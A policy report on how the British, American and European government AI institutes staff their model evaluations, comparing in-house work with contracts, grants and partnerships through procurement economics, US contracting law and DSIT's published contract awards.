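# How government AI institutes use contractors, grantees and partners, and what this means for private AI regulators

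## What government AI institutes do and whom they rely on

Government AI institutes test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission's AI Office does some of the same technical work, but it is also a regulator and can fine companies. All three employ their own specialists and also draw on firms that build tests, university groups, non-profits, other public agencies and AI developers.

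Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and an institute needs to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute's own staff may hold security clearances and know how to run models, but few of them will have worked with pathogens. A specialist biosecurity firm could write realistic test questions within weeks, though it may also sell its services to the developer. A university team has a laboratory and knows one class of organisms well, but it works more slowly and will want to publish. The developer knows the model best and can supply a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, but it has a financial interest in a reassuring answer. The institute may well use more than one of these groups, and for each it must decide who designs the work, who pays and who sees the results.

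### The British, American and European bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no separate legal existence. Its website describes it as a research organisation. It has no regulatory power to demand access to a model, and relies on agreements with the major developers. According to DSIT's annual report (DSIT, 2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has grown to over 100 technical staff. DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year.

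CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the centre's budget papers and agreements up to mid-2026 use the name CAISI. The centre develops voluntary standards and tests models that developers agree to share. It can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone may download them. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

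CAISI's position is much less secure than AISI's. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told ABC News that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

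For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. These figures are in an explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the text of the Act in the Congressional Record (2026) gives that statement effect over how agencies allocate the money. The $55 million that some accounts give as CAISI's annual budget, where others give about $10 million, is therefore the minimum for the whole agency's AI work. Members of Congress read the figures the same way in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST also holds a one-off $10 million for AI evaluation from a separate federal fund, and Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* dates this money to July 2024.

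CAISI may grow. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of the centre's existing base of $11 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) would provide less, up to $15 million in total. NIST's entire AI programme, of which CAISI is only one part, had funding for 82 full-time posts in fiscal 2026. According to ABC News, CAISI's allocation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

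The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, sets out the powers the office has had since 2 August 2026. It can require information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, according to a Commission reply to the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European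 Commission’s AI Office*.

Britain's AISI cannot compel anyone, but it seems to have a larger team for testing models than the AI Office does. The two staff figures are not quite comparable, because one counts AISI's technical staff and the other counts the AI Office's safety unit. The AI Office can insist on seeing a model, but it then needs enough skilled people to examine it.

### What an evaluation consists of

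An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It has six parts, of which the test questions are the most visible, and an institute may get each part from a different source.

The work starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and at which step an AI model could help them. A lone graduate with some laboratory training who wanted to make a biological weapon would need different help from a well-funded group with its own experts. If the hardest step is hands-on laboratory work, the institute learns little about the danger by testing whether a model knows textbook facts. Some of the information needed for a good threat model is secret, which gives government staff an advantage that outside teams cannot easily match.

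Evaluators then turn the dangerous steps into tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions, some involve finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and some are trials in which volunteers do real but harmless laboratory work with or without the model's help. Having a model produce a working weapon would be too dangerous, so most tasks are stand-ins, and an expert has to judge whether each one is close enough to the real thing. The software for running tasks is easier to share. AISI's platform, Inspect, is open source, and DSIT calls it an international reference point for AI evaluations.

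The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. When a model refuses to answer, evaluators learn only that its safeguards worked on that occasion, not what the model can do. So they ask the developer for a version without safeguards, try many phrasings, give the model search and software tools, and allow it repeated attempts and plenty of computing time. Careless elicitation gives a capable model a low score, which evaluators cannot distinguish from that of a weak model. Institutes need the developer's cooperation most at this stage.

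Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade, but almost all other answers are hard. Grading a long laboratory plan, for example, requires either an expert with a marking scheme or a second AI model whose marks the evaluators have checked against experts' marks.

A model's score means little without a human baseline, which is the results of people who attempt the same tasks under similar conditions. A score of 60 per cent is a very different finding if practising virologists score 40 per cent than if they score 90. When the worry is that a model could help novices, the useful comparison is between novices who have the model and novices who have only the internet. Baselines are slow and expensive to produce because somebody has to recruit and pay scarce specialists, so evaluators are tempted to leave them out.

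The last part is interpretation, where evaluators use the scores to make a statement about risk, partly through statistics. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of all questions of that kind, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, and the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 50 and 70 per cent. An expert score of 65 per cent would therefore not prove that the model does worse than experts. If the questions are not a random sample, the calculation does not apply to other questions. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 argues that the statistical analysis of evaluation results is sounder when evaluators use an explicit model for it.

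It takes judgement as well as statistics to decide whether a model that scores 60 per cent on stand-in tasks would bring a real attacker closer to a real weapon. The results must also be in a form that officials can use. In its work on cyberattacks, for example, AISI found that two recent open-weight models perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. This is more useful to a minister than a table of scores because it gives a rough idea of how long the government has before an ability becomes available to anyone with a computer large enough to run the model.

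### Four ways of getting outside help

Institutes get outside help through contracts, grants, unpaid agreements, and secondments or advisory panels. The table gives the usual starting position for each, though the parties do negotiate changes.

| Form | Who sets the task | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The institute, in a specification | The institute | The institute, or the supplier with a broad licence to the institute | The institute; the supplier needs consent |
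| Grant | The recipient, within a theme the funder chooses | The institute, sometimes with other funders | The recipient | The recipient |
| Unpaid agreement | Both sides together | Each side covers its own costs | Whoever the agreement names; often each side keeps what it made | Whoever the agreement names, often after a check for confidential material |
| Secondment or advisory panel | The institute | The institute, the home employer or both | The institute | The institute; a panel may issue opinions of its own |

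In the biological weapon case, the specialist firm would normally work under a contract, the university team under a grant and the developer under an unpaid agreement. A virologist could also join the institute on secondment, working there for a fixed period while remaining employed by their home institution.

Contracts and grants differ mainly in who decides what the work should be. An institute that needs a particular test by a certain date has to buy it under a contract. A grant suits open questions, such as how to measure a model's reliability. NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University a grant for a research centre on safe AI systems, whose work includes better methods of measurement and evaluation. The distinction can blur, since the grant programme supports research that fits NIST's own objectives. Legislators also sometimes choose the theme. For example, the House Appropriations Committee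 wants part of CAISI's 2027 funding to go to grants on the security and location of AI chips.

Institutes use unpaid agreements to get things they would struggle to buy, especially early access to models. The most common form is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. AISI has one with Google DeepMind for joint research, and CAISI has one with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a binding US contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but no money. CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit.

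The AI Office can seek advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). DSIT brings outside specialists into the department through its Expert Exchange Programme.

NIST plans to expand CAISI by both hiring staff and buying from outside suppliers. Of the extra $16 million it has requested for the centre, about $5.1 million would pay for staff and their benefits. About $5.9 million would go outside: $3.0 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other services from non-federal suppliers and $0.8 million for grants. Much of the rest would go on equipment, communications and utilities. The line for other services can cover routine purchases as well as expertise,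 so the outside share of the actual evaluation work may be smaller than these sums suggest.

### The expertise gap and the case for private regulators

People disagree about whether governments can acquire enough technical knowledge, fast enough, to regulate AI themselves. The claim that they cannot is called the expertise gap, and there is evidence for it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement duties and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that when the office had just over 125 staff, it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. AISI is evidence against the claim, since it has hired senior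 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind into a government department. The AI Office has made some similar hires, but one came from AISI and so did not add to the total number of experts in public service.

Some scholars argue that governments should address the expertise gap by licensing private organisations to oversee AI companies, which would be required to hire them. In a regulatory market, these private regulators compete to meet safety outcomes set by government. The institutes' mixed model, in which public experts work alongside contractors, grantees and borrowed experts, could count for or against this argument. If a fairly small public staff can specify outside work, judge it and replace poor suppliers, then a government can obtain scarce knowledge and keep the authority to regulate. If the staff cannot do that, or if they depend on a handful of firms that also serve AI developers,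 then private parties already do much of the oversight without a licence or the duties that come with one, and a formal licensing system might be an improvement. The contracts, grants and agreements that the institutes have signed so far are the best available evidence of which case is closer to the truth.

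## Deciding what to do in-house and what to buy

Economists use the term "make-or-buy decision" for the choice between employing people to do a task and paying a supplier to do it. They first studied it in private companies, but much of the reasoning also applies to an institute that has to test a new AI model.

### The cost of making contracts

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist because using markets has costs. People could in principle buy every piece of work from one another, but they would have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and sign a contract for each exchange. A company replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within limits.

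This matters most for long-term services. The buyer cannot predict exactly what it will want, so the contract describes the service in general terms and the buyer settles the details later. The more the buyer directs the work, the closer the relationship comes to what Coase called a firm.

AI institutes have a serious problem when their needs change after they sign a contract. Suppose an institute signs a contract in January for biology tests on a model due in June, and by June the model's most worrying new skill is in hacking. The head of an in-house team can move people to the new problem the same day if they have the skills. An institute that uses a supplier must negotiate a change and probably pay for it.

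### When a contractor can cut quality

Even a signed contract may leave out something the government cares about. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a manager runs a public service, either as an independent contractor or as a government employee. The manager gets a fixed payment for a basic service, and no contract can fully describe good quality.

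The manager can put effort into two things:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the public.
- Effort *i* goes into improving quality. It produces a gain of *β(i)* after any extra running costs.

The effort costs the manager *e + i*. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, and neither kind of change breaks the contract. The outcome therefore depends on who has the right to approve changes.

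In the model, a contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements. If the government replaced the employee, it could still use part of the idea, losing only a share *λ* (between 0 and 1) of the gain. The employee gets half of that share.

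| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

Here c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, b′(e) the extra damage to quality and β′(i) the extra improvement. The 1 on the right is the cost of that unit. The contractor's condition leaves out the damage because the government bears it, so the contractor cuts costs too far. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, since it gets only half the benefit. The employee takes the damage into account but receives so little of any gain that they put too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

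As an invented example, suppose the manager of an evaluation could replace the virologists who grade answers with an AI model, and that doing so would take effort worth £10,000. The change would save £50,000 but reduce the value of the results by £45,000, so society would lose £5,000 once the effort is counted. A contractor would still make the change, because it would keep the whole saving and gain £40,000 after effort. An employee would leave the virologists in place, because they could get at most £2,500, half of what remains of the saving after subtracting the lost value.

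Suppose that another £10,000 of effort would produce better test questions, worth £30,000. The contractor would get £15,000 of that and so does the work, but the employee, with λ at one half, would get only £7,500 and does not. If both the better questions and the cheaper grading are possible, society gains £15,000 overall by using the contractor. If only the cheaper grading is possible, society does better with the employee.

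Hart and colleagues reach the same conclusions with a general model, in which contractors always have lower costs but their quality may be higher or lower. The case for buying is strong when cost-cutting does little harm, or when innovation matters and a contract can control the harm. The case for using public employees is strong when cost-cutting does a lot of harm and either new ideas would add little or employees have good incentives to produce them.

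Hart and colleagues mainly applied their argument to prisons. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the three may have counted injuries differently. At a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what kinds of workers the company should employ, but the company still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the government did not do all it could to enforce them. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that these samples are very small, but the New Jersey case shows that a clear contract term achieves little if nobody enforces it.

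They thought weapons were a good thing to buy, because a government can set performance requirements and test the finished product. They thought foreign policy was a bad thing to buy, because the government keeps changing what it wants and would have to pay the contractor for each change. AI evaluations include both kinds of work. An institute can inspect a set of 500 questions with an answer key before it pays. Elicitation is much harder to inspect, because a low score may mean only that the supplier didn't try very hard.

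The model only partly fits AI evaluation, because it assumes that once the contract begins, the government has no other supplier and the contractor has no other customer. Evaluators may want repeat business, which gives them a reason to do careful work, but some of that business comes from the developers whose models they test. Competition helps most when customers can judge quality, so Hart and colleagues expected it to work better for schools than for hospitals, where patients often cannot tell whether they have received poor care. AI evaluations are more like hospital care, because their quality is also hard for customers to judge.

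Oliver Williamson, another economist of contracts, added a consideration besides cost and quality in his 1999 article *Public and Private Bureaucracies*. He argued that some state work, with foreign affairs as his main example, chiefly requires probity, by which he meant loyalty and honesty in carrying out the task. Public bureaucracies have weak financial incentives, many procedures and secure jobs, which make them slow but also give officials less reason to slant their advice. Williamson did not think this justified public provision in general, but for an AI institute it is a reason to use public employees for work that involves secrets or frank advice to ministers.

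### Knowing enough to buy

An institute that buys work still needs people who understand what they are buying. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, has argued this for decades. In *Sharing Power* (1994), he pointed out that every major US policy initiative since the Second World War had relied on public-private partnerships, and that this had not solved the government's problems. In *Contracting Fairness* (2016), he told a congressional subcommittee that a "smart buyer" must specify clearly what it wants, choose good suppliers and check what they deliver. A public body that can do this, and can replace a supplier if necessary, is an informed buyer.

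Kettl supported contracting, which he said can quickly bring in expertise and short-term capacity. But he warned that relying heavily on contractors for a long-term mission could erode the government's own ability to carry it out. He analyzed the US Government Accountability Office's list of 32 high-risk areas of federal work and found that half suffered from poor contract management. Better contract management was also essential to half of the 24 removals from the list.

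In one of his examples, the federal government hired U.S. Investigative Services to carry out background checks on employees, and part of the company's pay depended on how many security clearances it approved. Investigators later found that the company had certified unfinished checks as complete. An institute that paid an evaluator for each completed test, without looking at how the evaluator ran it, would create much the same incentive.

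An institute probably needs to do some evaluations itself in order to be good at buying others. The surest way to find out whether a supplier has missed something in elicitation is to have somebody else try to get a higher score from the same model, and that person must know how to do the job. Kelman argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a government need not know how to produce what it buys, but needs different skills, such as choosing the right form of contract and managing the supplier. This is plausible for computers, which a buyer can try out, but less convincing for elicitation.

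### What US law reserves for officials

American law bars federal agencies from contracting out some functions, whatever the price. Under *Part 37* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies must generally rely on the private sector for commercial services, but they may not award a contract for an "inherently governmental" function. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), defines such a function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it.

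Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives examples of work that only government employees may do and work that contractors can generally do. Several resemble the work of an AI institute.

| Only officials may do this | A contractor may generally do this |
|---|---|
| Decide agency policy, including the content of regulations | Supply analysis and options that officials use to develop policy |
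| Approve federal licences and inspections | Provide inspection services |
| Award a contract, and accept or reject the work | Give a technical opinion on bids, or help to assess another contractor's performance |
| Direct intelligence operations | Work where it may see confidential business information |
| Draft testimony to Congress | Explain agency policy at conferences or in training courses |

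The ban therefore applies mainly to decisions, rather than to the work that leads up to them. A contractor could design, run and grade an evaluation of an AI model without breaking the ban, as long as an official decided what the government should do about the result. The regulation warns, however, that permitted work can come close to being inherently governmental, depending on how the contractor performs it and how the agency manages it. For every service contract, an agency official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. In making that assessment, the official must give weight to how far the contract would restrict officials' discretion. Officials have little real discretion, despite their legal power to decide, if a contractor gives them a single recommendation that they have no means of questioning.

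The 2011 policy letter partly addresses this danger through a second category, critical functions, which an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission and operations. Contractors may do some of this work, but the agency must keep enough capability of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, the letter also guides agencies in managing work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. Elicitation looks like a critical function for an AI institute, because officials must be able to judge how well it was done before they can judge the evaluation.

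The ban is moving to a different part of the regulation as the government rewrites its purchasing rules. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, says the ban now has its own subpart in interim guidance. In June 2026 the government proposed making this arrangement permanent. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, an account by the law firm Schwabe, finds that the substance of the ban carries over. Under the same proposals, any section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the government renewed it.

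The ban covers contracts for services but not grants or unpaid agreements, so an institute that uses either of those has to set a similar limit for itself.

### Applying the tests to an evaluation

The theory and the American rule suggest five questions about any task. Can the institute specify good work and recognise it? Will it need the work constantly or only occasionally? Does the task require secret information? Could the institute choose among several suppliers? Does the task include a judgement that only the state should make? The table gives likely answers for the main parts of an evaluation.

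| Task | Easy to specify and check? | Need | Secret information? | Several suppliers? | State judgement? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and paying human participants | Yes | Occasional | Rarely | Yes | No | Buying |
| Building the threat model | No | Lasting | Often | Few | Partly | In-house, with outside advice |
| Writing test tasks | Partly | Occasional in each field | Sometimes | Few in each field | No | Buying, with in-house review |
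| Building test software | Yes | Lasting | Rarely | Yes | No | Either |
| Eliciting the model's full ability | No | Lasting | Often | Few | No | In-house |
| Grading answers | Yes, by re-marking a sample | Occasional | Sometimes | Yes | No | Buying, with checks |
| Interpreting the scores | No | Lasting | Often | Few | Partly | In-house |
| Advising ministers | No | Lasting | Often | No | Yes | In-house |

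Recruiting trial participants is the clearest case for buying. An institute can ask a contractor for 200 biology graduates who have never worked with viruses, check their records and refuse to pay for those who do not qualify. It also may not need another such group for a year. The institute should still design the trial in-house, because the choice of participants determines what the result means.

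It is harder to decide whether to write tasks in-house or buy them. An institute cannot sensibly employ an expert in every kind of pathogen, chemical and computer system, but it also cannot be sure that an outside expert's questions test the dangerous step rather than a related but easier one. To check, it could ask a second expert to review a sample, or write a few tasks itself and compare them with the outside expert's. Secrecy can override these considerations if a realistic task would itself help an attacker. The institute may then want only people with security clearance to see the task, though some outside specialists will have that clearance.

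The case for keeping advice to ministers in-house is that the public can hold ministers and their officials to account for how they weigh a risk of unknown size against the drawbacks of acting. This applies even if outsiders would give equally good advice. Outside experts can still explain the evidence and say what they would do.

### What £2.5 million buys

Suppose that a specialist costs an institute £200,000 a year, including salary, pension, employer's taxes, equipment and management. Then £2.5 million pays for 12.5 staff-years, or about three people for four years. This calculation leaves out several things that matter when comparing hiring with a contract of the same value.

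One drawback of hiring a team is delay. If it takes six months to fill each post and complete security checks, the institute gets no work from the new team in that time. It doesn't pay their salaries during those months, but it may miss an important model, and it may lose money it hasn't spent by the end of the financial year. If each new hire then works at half speed for the first three months while learning the job, the institute loses about 1.6 staff-years of work, worth about £310,000.

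A contract also has costs beyond the supplier's fee, because the institute's own staff must write the specification, answer questions and check the work. Suppose a supplier charges £1,500 a day and a working year has 220 days. A year of one person's time then costs £330,000, so £2.5 million buys about 7.6 person-years. If managing the contract takes 1.5 staff-years at £200,000 each, that adds £300,000, or 12 per cent, and brings the total to £2.8 million. The same money would pay for 14 staff-years in-house.

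On these assumptions, the choice also depends on how often the institute needs a skill. A day of the supplier's time costs £1,680 including supervision, so hiring someone at a full cost of £200,000 a year breaks even at about 119 days. An institute should therefore buy a virologist's time if it needs only 40 days a year, but hire an elicitation specialist if it needs one all year. If attracting that specialist raised the full cost to £300,000 a year, the break-even point would rise to about 179 days.

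When comparing the costs of contractors and employees, the hardest thing to value is the knowledge the institute keeps after the work ends. A contractor can hand over a report and a set of tasks, but its staff take away much of what they learned about why certain methods failed. Employees can use that knowledge on the next model, at least until they leave. However, when a skill stops being useful, letting a contract end is easier than dismissing employees. Kettl argues that cost comparisons should cover the whole life of a programme, but says that there is no agreed method for making them. He cites a survey by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which found federal employees cheaper in 33 of 35 occupations, but warns that such studies use very different methods.

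### How countries have divided the work

Britain has gone furthest in employing its own people. The AI Security Institute has enough technical staff to do its own elicitation and interpretation and still examine what it buys. Its four-year research budget makes it unusually free to hire for lasting needs. One weakness of large in-house teams is that employees get little reward for new ideas, as in Hart and colleagues' model. Outside work can bring in methods that the staff would not have tried.

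The American centre, CAISI, relies on a small core of staff inside NIST. They can draw on the wider agency's long experience of measurement, so the centre's headcount understates the expertise available to it. But supervising outside work takes up a larger share of a small team's time. If ten specialists each spend a fifth of the year on it, the centre has the equivalent of eight specialists for its own work. If the planned 2027 expansion goes ahead, CAISI will need to hire enough technical people who can judge the outside work it pays for.

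Canada gave more of the work to research bodies from the start. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and two streams of research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities, runs the stream in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal agency with its own scientists, runs projects that the government directs. This division follows the theory quite closely, because open questions go to people who can choose their own approach, while a public body keeps the work that the government particularly needs.

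In May 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI institute. The centre already worked on technologies for making digital systems trustworthy, so the institute had researchers from its first day and avoided much of the hiring delay in the cost example. University staff can develop methods and run tests, but the government still needs its own officials to turn the findings into policy.

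In January 2025, India announced a hub-and-spoke design for its AI institute, in which a central hub coordinates projects carried out by universities, research institutions and private partners. This gives the institute access to many kinds of expertise, including knowledge of India's many languages, without moving everyone into one organisation. It also depends heavily on the hub's staff. If two universities report different scores for the same model, the staff have to work out whether the model behaved differently or one team tested it less well.

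## Buying evaluations by contract in Britain and the United States

An institute that buys part of an evaluation has to describe the work, find possible suppliers, choose between their bids and agree terms with the winner. Britain has the fullest public record of this process. DSIT buys on behalf of AISI and publishes notices of the contracts it awards. The older notices use the institute's original name, the AI Safety Institute.

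### Describing the work

Some work is easy to specify in numbers. In August 2025 the institute hired Prolific, a company that recruits people online for research studies, to find and pay participants. DSIT (2025) expected about 20 studies of "human uplift", which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. These studies would average 200 participants, each taking part for about four hours. DSIT also expected 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies, most with about 1,000 participants and none longer than 90 minutes.

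DSIT valued the Prolific contract at £5 million, which looks more like a maximum than a forecast. Even 40 impact studies of 1,000 people for 90 minutes each, plus all the uplift studies, would take about 76,000 participant-hours, so £5 million would come to about £66 an hour. The institute will probably spend less unless it runs several studies near its upper limit of 25,000 people or needs many participants with rare skills.

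The department also had to specify the method when it bought a laboratory trial. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) called for a randomised trial in which people with different amounts of biology training did a laboratory task with help from internet search, a leading AI model or a human expert. Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, won the £210,281 contract and had to work closely with AISI's staff to develop the trial.

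Test questions need more supervision. The consultancy Deloitte won a £950,000 contract in February 2025 to write chemistry and biology tasks and marking schemes, grade answers and supply expert baselines. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the institute would give detailed guidance for each item, and Deloitte would probably subcontract the laboratory studies, which made up 9 per cent of the contract.

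The institute has also bought information for its threat models, which it still builds itself. DSIT (2024) agreed to pay Faculty, a London AI company, £298,630 to map the safeguards of selected closed models and the ways an attacker might get round them. AISI's own safeguards team would then use Faculty's findings. DSIT (2026) similarly hired the research organisation RAND Europe for £348,959 to develop ways to identify and monitor the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure.

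The contract in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes the work most broadly. Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research non-profit, provides research and evaluations on hacking and on models' ability to act by themselves. DSIT put the initial value at £2.5 million and the total at £5 million, but did not explain what would make the sum double. Nobody could have listed all the necessary tests in July 2025, because many of the models did not exist yet. The two sides therefore agreed on the work in general terms, as Coase expected of contracts for long-term services.

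### Direct award or competition

DSIT can invite bids for a contract or give it to a chosen supplier without competition, which is called a direct award. A direct award is quicker, but the buyer has no rival offer to compare. The rules allow it only on certain grounds, such as when just one supplier is technically able to do the work.

DSIT used that ground twice in early 2024, stating that for technical reasons only one supplier could provide the service, but it did not say what the reasons were. It paid FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 for biology tests in which the model could use software tools (DSIT, 2024). It also paid Signature Science, a Texas consultancy, £148,897 for chemistry tests (DSIT, *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)*, 2024). Less than four months after the Signature Science notice, four suppliers bid for a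 £400,000 contract to build chemistry and biology tests, which Deloitte won (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The work was not identical, and a new institute in a hurry may not have known who else could do it, but the four bids make DSIT's unexplained claims harder to accept.

The department gave much fuller reasons in April 2025, when it proposed to pay Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, £720,000 to help produce the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat sits in AISI. Mila would find, employ and pay specialist writers, designers and copy-editors. In *International Resource* (2025), DSIT argued that no other organisation was suitable. The minister had appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Mila, to chair the report, and DSIT considered it essential that the writers answer to him, which they would under a contract with Mila. DSIT also said that Mila had the necessary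 expertise and the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning.

The argument depends mainly on Bengio's role. Many organisations can employ writers and copy-editors, and several could find AI experts, but only Mila was Bengio's own institute. In effect, the minister chose the supplier by choosing the chair. That is defensible for a report whose authority depends on its chair, especially as Bengio and Mila had already delivered two editions. The same argument would be weak for buying an evaluation, because an institute should be able to replace an evaluator who does poor work.

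The Mila award also followed a newer procedure, under the Procurement Act 2023. DSIT published its reasons for the award on 23 April and announced its decision on 19 May. It then had to wait until 29 May before signing, which gave other suppliers time to object. Work could start on 3 June, 41 days after the first notice. In the FutureHouse case, DSIT published its notice on the day it concluded the contract, too late for an objection to stop it.

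Most of the institute's later contracts went through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers. A firm can apply to join at any time by showing that it meets some basic conditions. When a department needs something, it sends its specification to suppliers in the relevant category, who bid for the contract. The institute has mainly used the government's AI list, although it found Imperial through a list for research services. DSIT does not have to advertise these competitions publicly, so a suitable university laboratory that has never joined the list may not hear of them.

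The alternative is an open procedure, in which the department advertises to everyone. DSIT used one for the £950,000 chemistry and biology contract. It published the tender on 13 August 2024, gave suppliers a month to bid and concluded the contract on 10 February 2025, almost six months later. Despite the wider advertising, it received three bids, one fewer than in the earlier competition for similar work through the AI list.

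### Scoring the bids

DSIT chose Rethink Priorities UK from 18 bidders, 13 of them small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the marks, price for 20 per cent and social value (wider public benefits, such as training or jobs) for 10 per cent.

The notice does not include the formula for turning prices into marks. A common one gives the cheapest bid 100 marks and every other bid 100 × (lowest price ÷ that bid's price). The table applies this formula to two invented bids.

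| | Bid A | Points for A | Bid B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (70%) | 85 | 59.5 | 70 | 49 |
| Price (20%) | £2.5 million, so 80 | 16 | £2.0 million, so 100 | 20 |
| Social value (10%) | 60 | 6 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | | 81.5 | | 77 |

Bid A wins although it costs £500,000 more. It gains 10.5 points from its 15-mark lead on quality and loses only 4 on price. Bid B already has full marks for price, so charging less would not raise its own score, but it would reduce A's. To match A's score, B would have to cut its price to about £1.44 million.

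With these weights, the result depends heavily on the quality marks. If the assessors gave A 78 instead of 85, A's total would fall to 76.6 and B would win. They therefore need an informed buyer's knowledge to tell a good proposal from one that is only well written.

It is harder to tell how much price mattered in other competitions. DSIT listed price as the only criterion in its notice of Deloitte's £950,000 award. But in the invitation to bid, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), it had said that price was not the only criterion and that the others were in the tender documents. DSIT also listed only price in the Prolific notice, so it would be unsafe to conclude that Prolific simply made the cheaper of the two offers.

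### Length, deliverables and ownership

The institute's early contracts were short. DSIT hired Gray Swan, an American AI security company, for eight weeks at £128,770 to work on safeguards and measure hacking ability (DSIT, 2024). It hired Faculty for three months at £1,054,475 to research subjects including ways to bypass a model's safeguards and the use of AI for targeted email fraud (DSIT, 2024).

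Short contracts let an institute change direction, but they can run out before the work is done. DSIT made a direct award of £195,434 to Pattern Labs, another AI security company, for hacking tests and advice on safeguards (DSIT, 2024). In April 2024 the department amended the notice to change the end date and raise the value by half, to £293,151.

Several contracts ended on 31 March, the last day of the British government's financial year, so their length may have depended more on the budget than on the work. Two of these were large. In October 2024, DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small British company, for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, through which the institute wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests (DSIT, 2025). Two months later, DSIT hired the consultancy Capgemini on a contract of about 15 weeks, worth £1.875 million, as a "Strategic Business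 Partner" to support its work with outside developers of evaluations (DSIT, 2025).

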